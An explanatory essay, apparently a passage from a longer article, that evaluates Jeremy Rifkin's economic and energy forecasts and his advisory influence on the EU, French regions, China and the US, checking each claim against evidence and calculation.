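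A 2004 edition renewed the forecast. Its publisher's text, which the bookseller Powell's reproduces, claimed that the country had lost nearly three million jobs in ten years, but payrolls had grown by about 17 million over that decade. That figure was roughly right only for the period since 2001.

The best recent evidence for Rifkin's forecast about work comes from white-collar employment. In November 2026 Axios reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause.

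But the cause is unsettled. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), published that February, dated the losses in the main white-collar industries from late 2022 and also blamed companies' overhiring during the pandemic. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022, so AI almost certainly did not start the decline, although it may be prolonging it. Levanon (2026), in *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*, said more firmly that AI was "starting to eliminate office jobs", but noted a shortage of blue-collar workers as well. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. Even if it is correct, 1.5 million jobs is about one in a hundred, far fewer than the nearly three in four that Rifkin had warned about.

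### Early or wrong

The MIT economist David Autor made the main case against such forecasts in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Machines usually take over some of a job's tasks, which can make the remaining tasks more valuable. Machines also lower prices and raise incomes, and people spend the extra money on other goods and services that need workers.

Autor used the example of bank tellers, an occupation Rifkin expected to disappear. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet the country had slightly more tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches were cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The remaining tellers spent more time selling services to customers. Teller employment has since fallen considerably as customers moved to banking by phone. The mechanism can delay job losses without preventing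 them, and it protects total employment better than it protects any particular job.

Rifkin's defenders can say that he was early. Two decades after the book, strategy+business' *The End of Work, Revisited* found his view "far more likely" than it had once seemed, and Aliende Povedano (2024), in *Assessing the truth and economic implications of Rifkin's 30-year-old 'End of Work'*, notes that economists still debate how technology affects employment. The defenders' one good argument is that AI systems now do many things that people do without being able to explain how. Autor relied partly on the difficulty of programming machines to do such things, so the pattern that held for cash machines may not hold for AI.

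But some of what Rifkin said was wrong. In 1996 he claimed that three quarters of the world's jobs were so simple that existing technology could replace them. Employers have not replaced that many in the thirty years since, even with much better technology.

His longer forecast could still come true. If it does, employment among people aged 25 to 54 should fall and stay low even during a boom, while output per hour grows quickly. Pay should also weaken in jobs that machines cannot yet do, as displaced workers crowd into them. If office jobs disappear but employment and wages rise in nursing or construction, Autor's account fits better. Care work is already growing. Quartz describes one monthly jobs report in which health care and related care accounted for 124,000 of just over 130,000 new jobs. Rifkin's forecast for "the coming decades" has no fixed end date, but another decade of fast productivity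 growth with steady employment among people aged 25 to 54 would make it very hard to argue that he was early rather than wrong.

### Access and almost free copies

In *The Age of Access* (2000) Rifkin argued that companies would increasingly rent things out or sell subscriptions to them, and customers would pay for access instead of owning things. In 1996 he had already described companies giving a technology away as a platform and selling a continuing relationship with the client. Streaming services and software subscriptions fit the forecast well. He also worried that businesses would end up charging for friendship, culture and most other experiences.

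In *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014), Rifkin argued that digital technology was driving the marginal cost of more and more goods close to zero. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit once the means of producing it exist. Competition pushes companies to adopt technology that lowers this cost and pushes prices down towards it. Rifkin concluded that companies would be left with little profit and that capitalism would lose its dominance within the century.

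Suppose an e-book costs $20,000 to write, edit and design, and 5 cents a copy to deliver. The average cost is $20.05 a copy if 1,000 people buy it and 25 cents if 100,000 do. If competition forces the price down to the marginal cost of 5 cents, the publisher takes in $5,000 from 100,000 copies and spends all of it on delivery. It cannot recover the $20,000 at that price, however many copies it sells.

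Unless the author works for nothing, somebody has to pay the fixed cost. Copyright lets a publisher charge more than 5 cents by keeping rival copies off the market, and subscriptions, advertising, donations or a public grant could also cover the cost. Rifkin expected the Collaborative Commons, his term for people producing and sharing goods through networks outside both market and state, to solve much of this problem. His examples in Common Dreams (2014) include health networks run by patients, crowdfunded businesses and alternative currencies. Crowdfunding can cover a fixed cost if enough people contribute before the product exists. Wikipedia and free software show that volunteers can do a great deal.

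Yet low marginal cost has also made some companies extremely profitable. A search engine or social network is very expensive to build but costs very little to extend to another user, so the largest firm can spread its costs over the most users, and rivals struggle to catch up.

The book was more optimistic about jobs than *The End of Work*. Rifkin told strategy+business that the nonprofit sector had grown faster than he expected, with American nonprofits' revenue up 41 per cent after inflation between 2000 and 2010, against 16.4 per cent for the whole economy. The sector also gained jobs during the 2007–09 recession while private employers cut them. This is good evidence that nonprofits can employ people, but weaker evidence for an economy outside market and state, because hospitals and universities earn much of that revenue from fees and government payments.

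### Fossil fuels and the year 2028

Rifkin predicted in the subtitle of *The Green New Deal* (2019) that "the Fossil Fuel Civilization Will Collapse by 2028". He reasoned that solar and wind power were becoming cheaper than fossil fuels, and that investors would leave coal, oil and gas before the mines, pipelines and power plants had paid for themselves.

Investment has moved in Rifkin's direction, but consumption has not. The International Energy Agency expected spending on clean energy, grids and efficiency in 2025 to be about twice that on fossil fuels. Yet its *Global Energy Review 2025* found that demand for coal, oil and gas all rose in 2024, with coal reaching a record, and fossil fuels still supplied about four fifths of the world's energy. In the *World Energy Outlook 2025* scenario based on governments' stated policies, oil demand peaks only around 2030. None of these figures makes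 a collapse by 2028 plausible.

### From empathy to water

*The Empathic Civilization* (2010) presents history as a widening of human sympathy, from the family to the nation and perhaps to all life, though each widening has needed more energy. In *The Age of Resilience* (2022), Rifkin declares the Age of Progress over (Earthbound Report, 2022) and wants societies to value adaptability above efficiency. Kirkus Reviews (2022) found worthy ideas in the book, "but spread much too thin". *Planet Aqua* (2024) argues that people have spent about 6,000 years trying to control water with ever larger waterworks, and that a warming climate will force them to adapt to water instead.

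### *Rescuing the Future*

Rifkin's book on AI, *Rescuing the Future*, appeared in September 2026. It begins with ontology, the philosophical study of what exists. In a "substance ontology", the world consists of inert things that people can extract, own and sell. In a "process ontology", it consists of flows and changing relationships, and both people and other living things act. In its summary of the book, also titled *Rescuing the Future*, the Foundation on Economic Trends writes that humans lived by the process view for 98 per cent of their history and abandoned it two thousand years ago. These figures don't quite match, because two per cent of our species' roughly 300,000 years is 6,000 years.

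Rifkin connects the first view with AI that a few technology giants run for profit. His alternative is the People's AI, which local communities would control and run on many small local computers. Each community would govern its own bioregion, an area with natural boundaries such as a river basin. The system would use "fog computing", which processes data on nearby routers and servers instead of sending all of it to a distant data centre. For example, a town could use sensors and a local server to predict floods on its own river and keep the data local.

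The link between the philosophy and the ownership is weak. A company can model a river as a changing process and still sell the water, and a village cooperative can treat its forest as timber. Local computing does not guarantee local control either. People can run AI models on their own machines, but large companies trained most of the best-known ones. Training is the expensive part, and a community that cannot pay for it depends on whoever paid.

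The foundation gives little evidence that such AI is spreading. It describes the People's AI as "quietly scaling" and even as "quietly overtaking Big-Tech AI in bioregions around the world", but its summary names no working system or place and gives no number of users. To support the claim of overtaking, Rifkin would need to show communities that own the computers, decide what the models do and use those models instead of the big companies' services.

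Radio Ecoshock's *Green Dreams and Ocean Screams* (2026), notes to an interview with Rifkin, reports that his book draws on his three-year conversation with ChatGPT and prints nine essays by the chatbot, with bibliographies. This is an odd choice for a book that opposes the power of big technology companies, since ChatGPT belongs to one of them. The programme's host recommended the book but complained that Rifkin used "ontology" as a catchphrase. He also called Rifkin's definition of the word, "the meaning of life", "shaky to wrong". That criticism is fair, because an ontology can hold that life has no meaning.

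Rifkin now seems more cautious in his forecasts about jobs. The Foundation on Economic Trends' page on his 1995 book, *The End of Work*, still describes a "steady and inevitable decline of jobs", but the foundation's summary of his new book does not mention employment. Radio Ecoshock quotes a milder account of the old forecast, presumably from the new book or its publicity, in which thinking machines "might eventually replace large segments of the workforce". This version is much easier to defend because it gives no date or number.

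## Advice to the European Union and other governments

The Foundation on Economic Trends' biography of Rifkin includes a March 2015 photograph of him with Jean-Claude Juncker, then President of the European Commission, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel. The foundation says he advised Juncker and two earlier Commission presidents, and now advises the Commission under Ursula von der Leyen. Politicians meet many writers and informally ask some of them for advice. Several governments went further and paid Rifkin's company, TIR Consulting Group, for written plans, but a government may not carry out a plan it has paid for. Laws, budgets and finished projects are better evidence that a government acted on his advice, although they may have had other causes.

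### Hydrogen, the European Dream and the five pillars

*The Hydrogen Economy* (2002) addressed the problem that the sun and wind do not supply electricity on demand. Rifkin proposed using spare electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, then storing the hydrogen. A fuel cell would later combine it with oxygen from the air to produce electricity and water. He expected homes and businesses to own fuel cells and trade power with each other, weakening oil companies and central utilities.

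Storing electricity as hydrogen wastes energy at each step. With typical modern equipment, 100 kilowatt-hours of wind power make hydrogen containing about 70. Compressing it uses several more, and the fuel cell turns roughly half of the rest back into electricity, leaving 30 to 35. A battery would return 85 to 90. Hydrogen is therefore a poor choice for cars or for storing power overnight, but it may make sense for storing solar power from summer until winter, because large batteries are too expensive to sit idle for months. Rifkin co-wrote *Entropy*, yet he was surprisingly relaxed about these losses in an interview with Belin (2008), *The Rifkin vision*, saying "There are losses but that is thermodynamics".

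In *A letter published in the readers section of Le Monde*, the French energy consultant Jancovici objected in 2002 that Rifkin had paid too little attention to quantities. He calculated that running all French cars on hydrogen from wind would take 600 terawatt-hours a year and a million windmills. The number of windmills is much too high, since about 90,000 modern three-megawatt turbines could produce that much electricity. But his objection was right, because 600 terawatt-hours is more than France generates from all sources, and battery cars could do the same driving on perhaps 100.

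*The European Dream* (2004) probably helped Rifkin find an audience in Brussels. He argued that Americans sought security in accumulating wealth and Europeans in their connections with other people, and that Europe's emphasis on quality of life, human rights and sustainable development better suited the new century. He also described the EU as an economic superpower that already rivalled the United States. That claim is much less convincing now, because the American economy has grown much faster and Britain has left the EU. Europeans do still live longer than Americans, as he pointed out.

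Rifkin put these ideas into a single programme in *The Third Industrial Revolution* (2011). He thought that economies changed fundamentally when a new source of energy arrived together with a new means of communication. Coal and steam came with cheap printing, and oil came with the telephone. Renewable energy would now come with the internet. The programme has five "pillars":

- a shift to renewable energy
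- buildings that generate their own power
- hydrogen and other storage
- a power grid that lets people share electricity as they share information online
- electric and fuel-cell vehicles

In 2008 he had described only the first four to Belin.

Rifkin wanted regions to build all five parts of his plan together because they depend on one another. If an office roof produces more electricity at noon than the building needs, the grid can send the surplus to a neighbour or to parked electric cars, and any left over can be used to make hydrogen, which stores the energy for later. The office cannot sell its surplus without the grid, and its neighbour has no solar power after dark unless some has been stored. This interdependence also gave regions a reason to commission a master plan from Rifkin rather than only install solar panels.

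The science journalist Dickson, who had made a similar case for alternative technology forty years earlier, found Rifkin's vision attractive but doubted that technology alone would bring the social change. Dickson argued that oil companies and other powerful interests would resist it, so it needed grassroots political commitment. Renewable power has since grown enormously, but much of it comes from large wind and solar farms owned by big companies. Rifkin had accepted such farms only as a short-term measure.

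### Romano Prodi and the hydrogen billions

Romano Prodi was President of the European Commission, the EU's executive, from 1999 to 2004. Rifkin told Belin that after talking to Prodi in 2002 he decided to spend half his time in Europe. According to some biographies, Rifkin also wrote a strategic paper committing the EU to a multi-billion-euro plan for hydrogen research.

In Italy Magazine's *Prodi urged to steer EU on energy* (2006), Rifkin credits Prodi with a €2 billion programme for hydrogen fuel cells, but the budget was much smaller. The Commission launched an advisory group on hydrogen and fuel cells on 10 October 2002. Times Higher Education's *Commission launches High Level Group on Hydrogen and Fuel Cells* (2002) reprints the press release. The Commission had spent €120 million on such research in its 1999–2002 programme and expected to increase this substantially. The release also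 gives a figure of €2.12 billion, but this was the 2003–06 budget for a whole research theme, "Sustainable development, global change and ecosystems". Rifkin may have mistaken this for the hydrogen budget.

*Hydrogen Energy and Fuel Cells* (2003), the report by the advisory group, the High Level Group for Hydrogen and Fuel Cells, suggests that the real sum was roughly $300 million. The group estimated that the $1.7 billion the Bush administration had proposed spending over five years was five to six times what it expected from the EU's new research programme.

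Rifkin was not among the group's 19 members, who came mostly from research institutes and companies such as Shell, Renault and Rolls-Royce. They worried that Europe was falling behind the United States and Japan. They also wanted hydrogen from nuclear power and from fossil fuels with carbon capture, both of which Rifkin opposed.

Prodi's own view was closer to Rifkin's. In a January 2004 speech, *European Hydrogen and Fuel Cell Technology Platform General Assembly* (Prodi, 2004), he accepted that hydrogen could come from fossil fuels but thought its use with renewable energy more important. He wanted a hydrogen economy based on renewables by the middle of the century, and mentioned a ten-year initiative with an indicative €2.8 billion of public and private money. He did not name Rifkin. Rifkin may well have strengthened Prodi's preference for renewables, but the EU would probably have funded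 hydrogen research without him. In June 2003, even President George W. Bush committed the United States to the hydrogen economy in a Joint Statement on Hydrogen Cooperation with EU leaders.

### The 2007 declaration

Better evidence of Rifkin's influence comes from the European Parliament. In September 2005, with Rifkin present, the Parliament's president and its five main political groups signed a manifesto for "green" hydrogen (hydrogen from renewable energy), Agence Europe (2005) reported. He returned in October 2006 to explain his theory to journalists, according to CORDIS's *Could hydrogen lead to a third industrial revolution*. Five members, including Vittorio Prodi, Romano's brother, then submitted a written declaration on a green hydrogen economy and a third industrial revolution.

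The European Parliament (2007) published the declaration on 22 May. Its signatories asked for a 30 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2020, and for renewables to supply 25 per cent of all energy and 33 per cent of electricity by the same year. They also wanted hydrogen infrastructure in every member state by 2025, and power grids as open as the internet. The last two demands, like the declaration's title, came directly from Rifkin's programme.

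Of the Parliament's 785 members, 420 signed the hydrogen declaration, according to Bellona's *European Parliament adopts declaration for the development of a hydrogen economy* (2007). That was 27 more than a majority required. Biographies often describe the declaration as the Parliament's formal endorsement of the Third Industrial Revolution. The Greens/EFA group, one of whose members was a sponsor, called it the Parliament's "official position" in *Green hydrogen economy* (2007). Under the rules of the time, the Parliament published declarations signed by a majority of members and sent them to the Commission and national governments.

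Members of the European Parliament signed written declarations individually, without a plenary debate or vote, and the Commission and governments had no duty to act on them. In April 2008 the Parliament confirmed that a declaration could not contain decisions that required other procedures, according to Parltrack's *EP Rules of Procedure, Rule 116*. A member writing later in The Parliament Magazine's *Should European Parliament call time on its written declarations procedure* thought that a declaration represented only its signatories. That seems too dismissive of a declaration that most members signed, but it is closer to the practical effect.

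The timing also weakens the claim that the declaration shaped EU climate policy. National leaders had agreed the main targets in March 2007, two months before the declaration. These were a 20 per cent cut in emissions and 20 per cent of energy from renewables by 2020, and leaders did not raise them to match the declaration. Emissions in 2020 were about 30 per cent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic, and renewables provided more than a third of electricity. Hydrogen made much less progress, and in 2025 several member states had no public hydrogen filling station.

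In October 2007 the Commission proposed €470 million for a joint research programme with industry on fuel cells and hydrogen, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs have different views on hydrogen package* (2007). Rifkin and his allies had lobbied for such support, but so had the companies that would share the money.

### Merkel, Barroso and the claim of influence

Most of what biographies say about Rifkin's work with Merkel and José Manuel Barroso, Prodi's successor, comes from Rifkin himself. He told Belin that Merkel had invited him to Berlin to debate how to make the German economy grow. In 2007, while Germany held the EU's rotating presidency, he gave the opening address at a meeting of environment ministers. That December, he and a group of business leaders met in Barroso's office to discuss bringing the EU's technology research groups together.

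José Sócrates, Portugal's prime minister, asked Rifkin to bring in his team as the country prepared to take over the EU presidency. The team and other contributors wrote a 35-page paper to accompany the Commission's Strategic Energy Technology Plan, a programme for research on low-carbon energy. Belin also credits Rifkin with contributing ideas to the paper, which European leaders received in November 2007. According to a profile in European Business Review, he also held advisory roles during the French and Slovenian presidencies.

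Belin introduced the interview by suggesting that "perhaps no other author or thinker" had influenced EU climate and energy policy more than Rifkin, a line the Foundation on Economic Trends quotes on its website. The praise came from a specialist magazine, but Belin compared Rifkin only with authors and thinkers. He could be the most influential of them and still matter much less than ministers, commissioners, energy companies or the price of oil. *Climate Energy Package and Modus Operandi of European Politics*, from the French foreign policy institute Ifri, describes the Commission's climate proposals of January 2008 as a "fragile compromise" after months of difficult negotiations.

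Germany and the EU had begun moving away from fossil fuels before Rifkin's 2011 book appeared. Germany had guaranteed payments to producers of renewable power since 2000, and the EU had required large polluters to hold emission permits since 2005. Yet the Foundation's biography presents the book as the "blueprint" for the EU's transition, and quotes the news site EurActiv as saying that it was arguably Germany's blueprint too. Sigmar Gabriel, when he was Germany's economy minister, called Rifkin the worldwide "ambassador of the energy transition", which is a better description because an ambassador promotes a policy that other people have made.

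Rifkin's site also calls him a principal architect of "Smart Europe", which it describes as the EU's long-term economic plan. According to the site, the EU launched the plan on 31 January 2017 at a European Central Bank conference where he gave a keynote speech, and announced it a week later at an event with a Commission vice-president. But the Commission had already published its strategy for a digital single market in May 2015 and a large package of energy laws in November 2016. He may have advised officials on these before the 2017 events, but giving a keynote speech does not show that he designed them.

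### Plans for three regions

TIR Consulting Group worked directly for regional and national governments. According to Rifkin's site, the group brings together renewable energy, construction, transport and electronics companies, as well as economic modellers. Such companies have useful practical knowledge, but they would profit from carrying out the group's advice and so have little reason to recommend building less.

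The best-documented European plan by Rifkin's team is for Nord-Pas-de-Calais, a former coal and steel region in northern France. Philippe Vasseur, who headed the regional chamber of commerce, told the Assemblée nationale that he and his colleagues invited Rifkin in 2012 and that the president of the regional council was also interested. The region then asked for a master plan, according to a European Commission case study. Rifkin's team and more than 120 people from the region spent nine months on it, according to the École de Paris du management, and launched it in 2013.

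Enerzine's *Le Nord-pas de calais veut mener sa propre révolution industrielle* lists promises of €200 billion in public and private investment, 165,000 net jobs and an economy €10 billion a year larger than it would otherwise be. Spread over the years to 2050, the investment comes to about €5.4 billion a year. An extract in P2P Foundation's *Nord-Pas de Calais Third Industrial Revolution Master Plan 2013* puts the gain at more than 150,000 net jobs, and the loss at 100,000 if the region carried on as before. If the planners measured the gain against that loss, employment in 2050 would be only about 50,000 higher than at the start.

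The region's own fund was tiny compared with the planned investment. HuffPost's *How the Third Industrial Revolution Can Transform France*, written from the region's point of view, describes a fund that would open in 2016 with €50 million and a public savings account that had collected €7 million in nine months. Even if every euro in the fund attracted five more, the total would be €300 million, or 0.15 per cent of the planned investment.

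The programme, now called Rev3, survived a merger of regions and a change from a Socialist to a conservative regional president, so local politicians clearly thought it worth keeping. C2RP (2023) counts nearly 1,500 projects in almost ten years. Lille's Catholic University, for example, set out to cut energy use and emissions in its own district. The programme aimed for 37,000 jobs by 2020, but Le Monde's *La « troisième révolution industrielle » des Hauts-de-France embarque les étudiants* (2019) found that nobody had yet published a review with figures.

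A count of projects also does not show how many would have gone ahead anyway. C2RP describes most of them as initiatives of local companies, councils, universities and associations. EELV (2014), the French Green party, noted that the regional council had been adopting sustainable development plans before Rifkin arrived. *Les contradictions théoriques et empiriques du modèle rifkinien de troisième révolution industrielle* (Beaurain, Petit and Villalba, 2024) is more critical and finds contradictions in both his model and the region's use of it. Rifkin probably gave the region a shared name and some publicity for work already partly under way, which may have been worth paying for but is much less than 165,000 jobs.

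In 2016 the company also worked on plans for Luxembourg and the Rotterdam–The Hague metropolitan region. The Dutch plan covered 23 municipalities and proposed a move to digital networks, clean energy and the reuse of materials. This was ambitious because Rotterdam has one of Europe's largest oil refining centres. In 2022 Shell decided to build a large plant in the port to make hydrogen from wind power. The plant is to supply Shell's own refinery first, which is very different from Rifkin's idea of neighbours trading power from their rooftops.

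Luxembourg's economy ministry, the national chamber of commerce and a business network jointly commissioned the country's study. It set out a path to an entirely renewable energy supply by 2050, a difficult goal for a country that imports most of its electricity and sells much of its petrol and diesel to foreign drivers. The 2050 deadline is still far off, but in 2023, seven years after the plan, renewables supplied about 12 per cent of Luxembourg's energy, the lowest share in the EU.

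### China's five-year plan

The boldest claim about Rifkin's influence is that Premier Li Keqiang and his colleagues made Rifkin's book "the core" of China's five-year plan for 2016–2020. Gardels wrote this in November 2015 in *China's New Five-Year Plan Embraces the Third Industrial Revolution*, four months before China's legislature approved the full plan. He edited The WorldPost, a HuffPost partner that had been publishing a series of Rifkin's essays. He had just met Li and other leaders in Beijing, but the remarks he quotes from Li are about consumption, internet technology and green growth, and do not mention Rifkin.

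There is earlier and better evidence that Li was interested. Dickson cites a December 2012 report by Xinhua, the official Chinese news agency, that Li, then about to become premier, had brought Rifkin's ideas to the attention of senior planning officials, including those at a government research centre. That makes it quite likely that Rifkin had some influence.

The plan has 80 chapters in an official translation, Central Compilation & Translation Press' *The 13th Five-Year Plan for Economic and Social Development* (2016). It describes "supply-side structural reform" as its main thread, which means cutting excess capacity and debt and making production more efficient. It aims to double 2010 output and personal income by 2020 under the leadership of the Communist Party.

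The plan is closest to Rifkin's ideas in its energy chapter, which includes smart grids, more small-scale generation and an "energy internet" linking power generation, transmission and storage. The Economist had used that phrase in 2004, so the planners may not have taken it from Rifkin. The chapter also includes new coal technology, shale gas and 58 gigawatts of working nuclear plants, although Rifkin had told Belin that a nuclear revival was "not going to happen". The target was for non-fossil sources to supply 15 per cent of energy in 2020, up from 12 per cent.

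The consultancy APCO Worldwide found that almost all the proposals in the Party's outline of the plan were existing policies or extensions of reforms from 2013. Rifkin may have contributed to the energy chapter, or at least given Li useful language for it, but he did not supply the core of the plan.

### The $16 trillion plan for the United States

In July 2021 TIR Consulting Group and its partners released *America 3.0*, a plan they had prepared for Charles Schumer, then Democratic majority leader of the US Senate. The plan proposed spending $16 trillion between 2022 and 2042 on a zero-emission network for energy, communication and transport. It predicted 15 to 22 million net new jobs and $2.90 of GDP for every dollar invested.

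Sixteen trillion dollars times 2.9 is about $46 trillion, or $2.3 trillion a year over 20 years, about a tenth of American output in 2021. If that total includes the building work, $16 trillion of it is the spending itself counted as output, and the lasting gains are $30 trillion.

The result depends heavily on what would have happened without the plan. Investment adds most to output when workers and machines are idle, because otherwise it draws them away from other projects. If half of the money and labour would have gone into projects with the same return, the plan would add only $23 trillion. The jobs forecast has a similar problem. The country had fewer than 9 million unemployed people in July 2021, so to fill 15 to 22 million extra jobs, employers would have to attract many people who were not looking for work, or recruit abroad.

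The plan also depends on large and lasting gains in productivity. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that federal purchases in the 2009 stimulus added between $0.50 and $2.50 of GDP per dollar, mostly in the short run and in a deep recession. A good railway or power line produces benefits for decades, so $2.90 per dollar over 20 years is possible for well-chosen projects. That return is much less plausible for $16 trillion of projects, because the best ones usually come first. In his books Rifkin relies on research that attributes most unexplained economic growth to more efficient use of energy. If that link is weaker than he thinks, the gains will be smaller.

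The gains are also worth less the later they arrive. If they arrived on average ten years after the spending, a 3 per cent discount rate would reduce $2.90 to about $2.16. Federal taxes usually take about 17 per cent of GDP, so $46 trillion of extra output would bring the government about $8 trillion, half the cost if it paid for everything.

Congress approved far less than Rifkin had proposed. The infrastructure law that President Biden signed in November 2021 was worth about $1.2 trillion, including roughly $550 billion in new spending over five years. That is about $110 billion a year, compared with $800 billion a year in Rifkin's plan. Much of the law's money went to roads, bridges and other conventional works. In July 2021, while negotiators were still cutting the bill, Bloomberg reported that Rifkin was "beyond disappointed".
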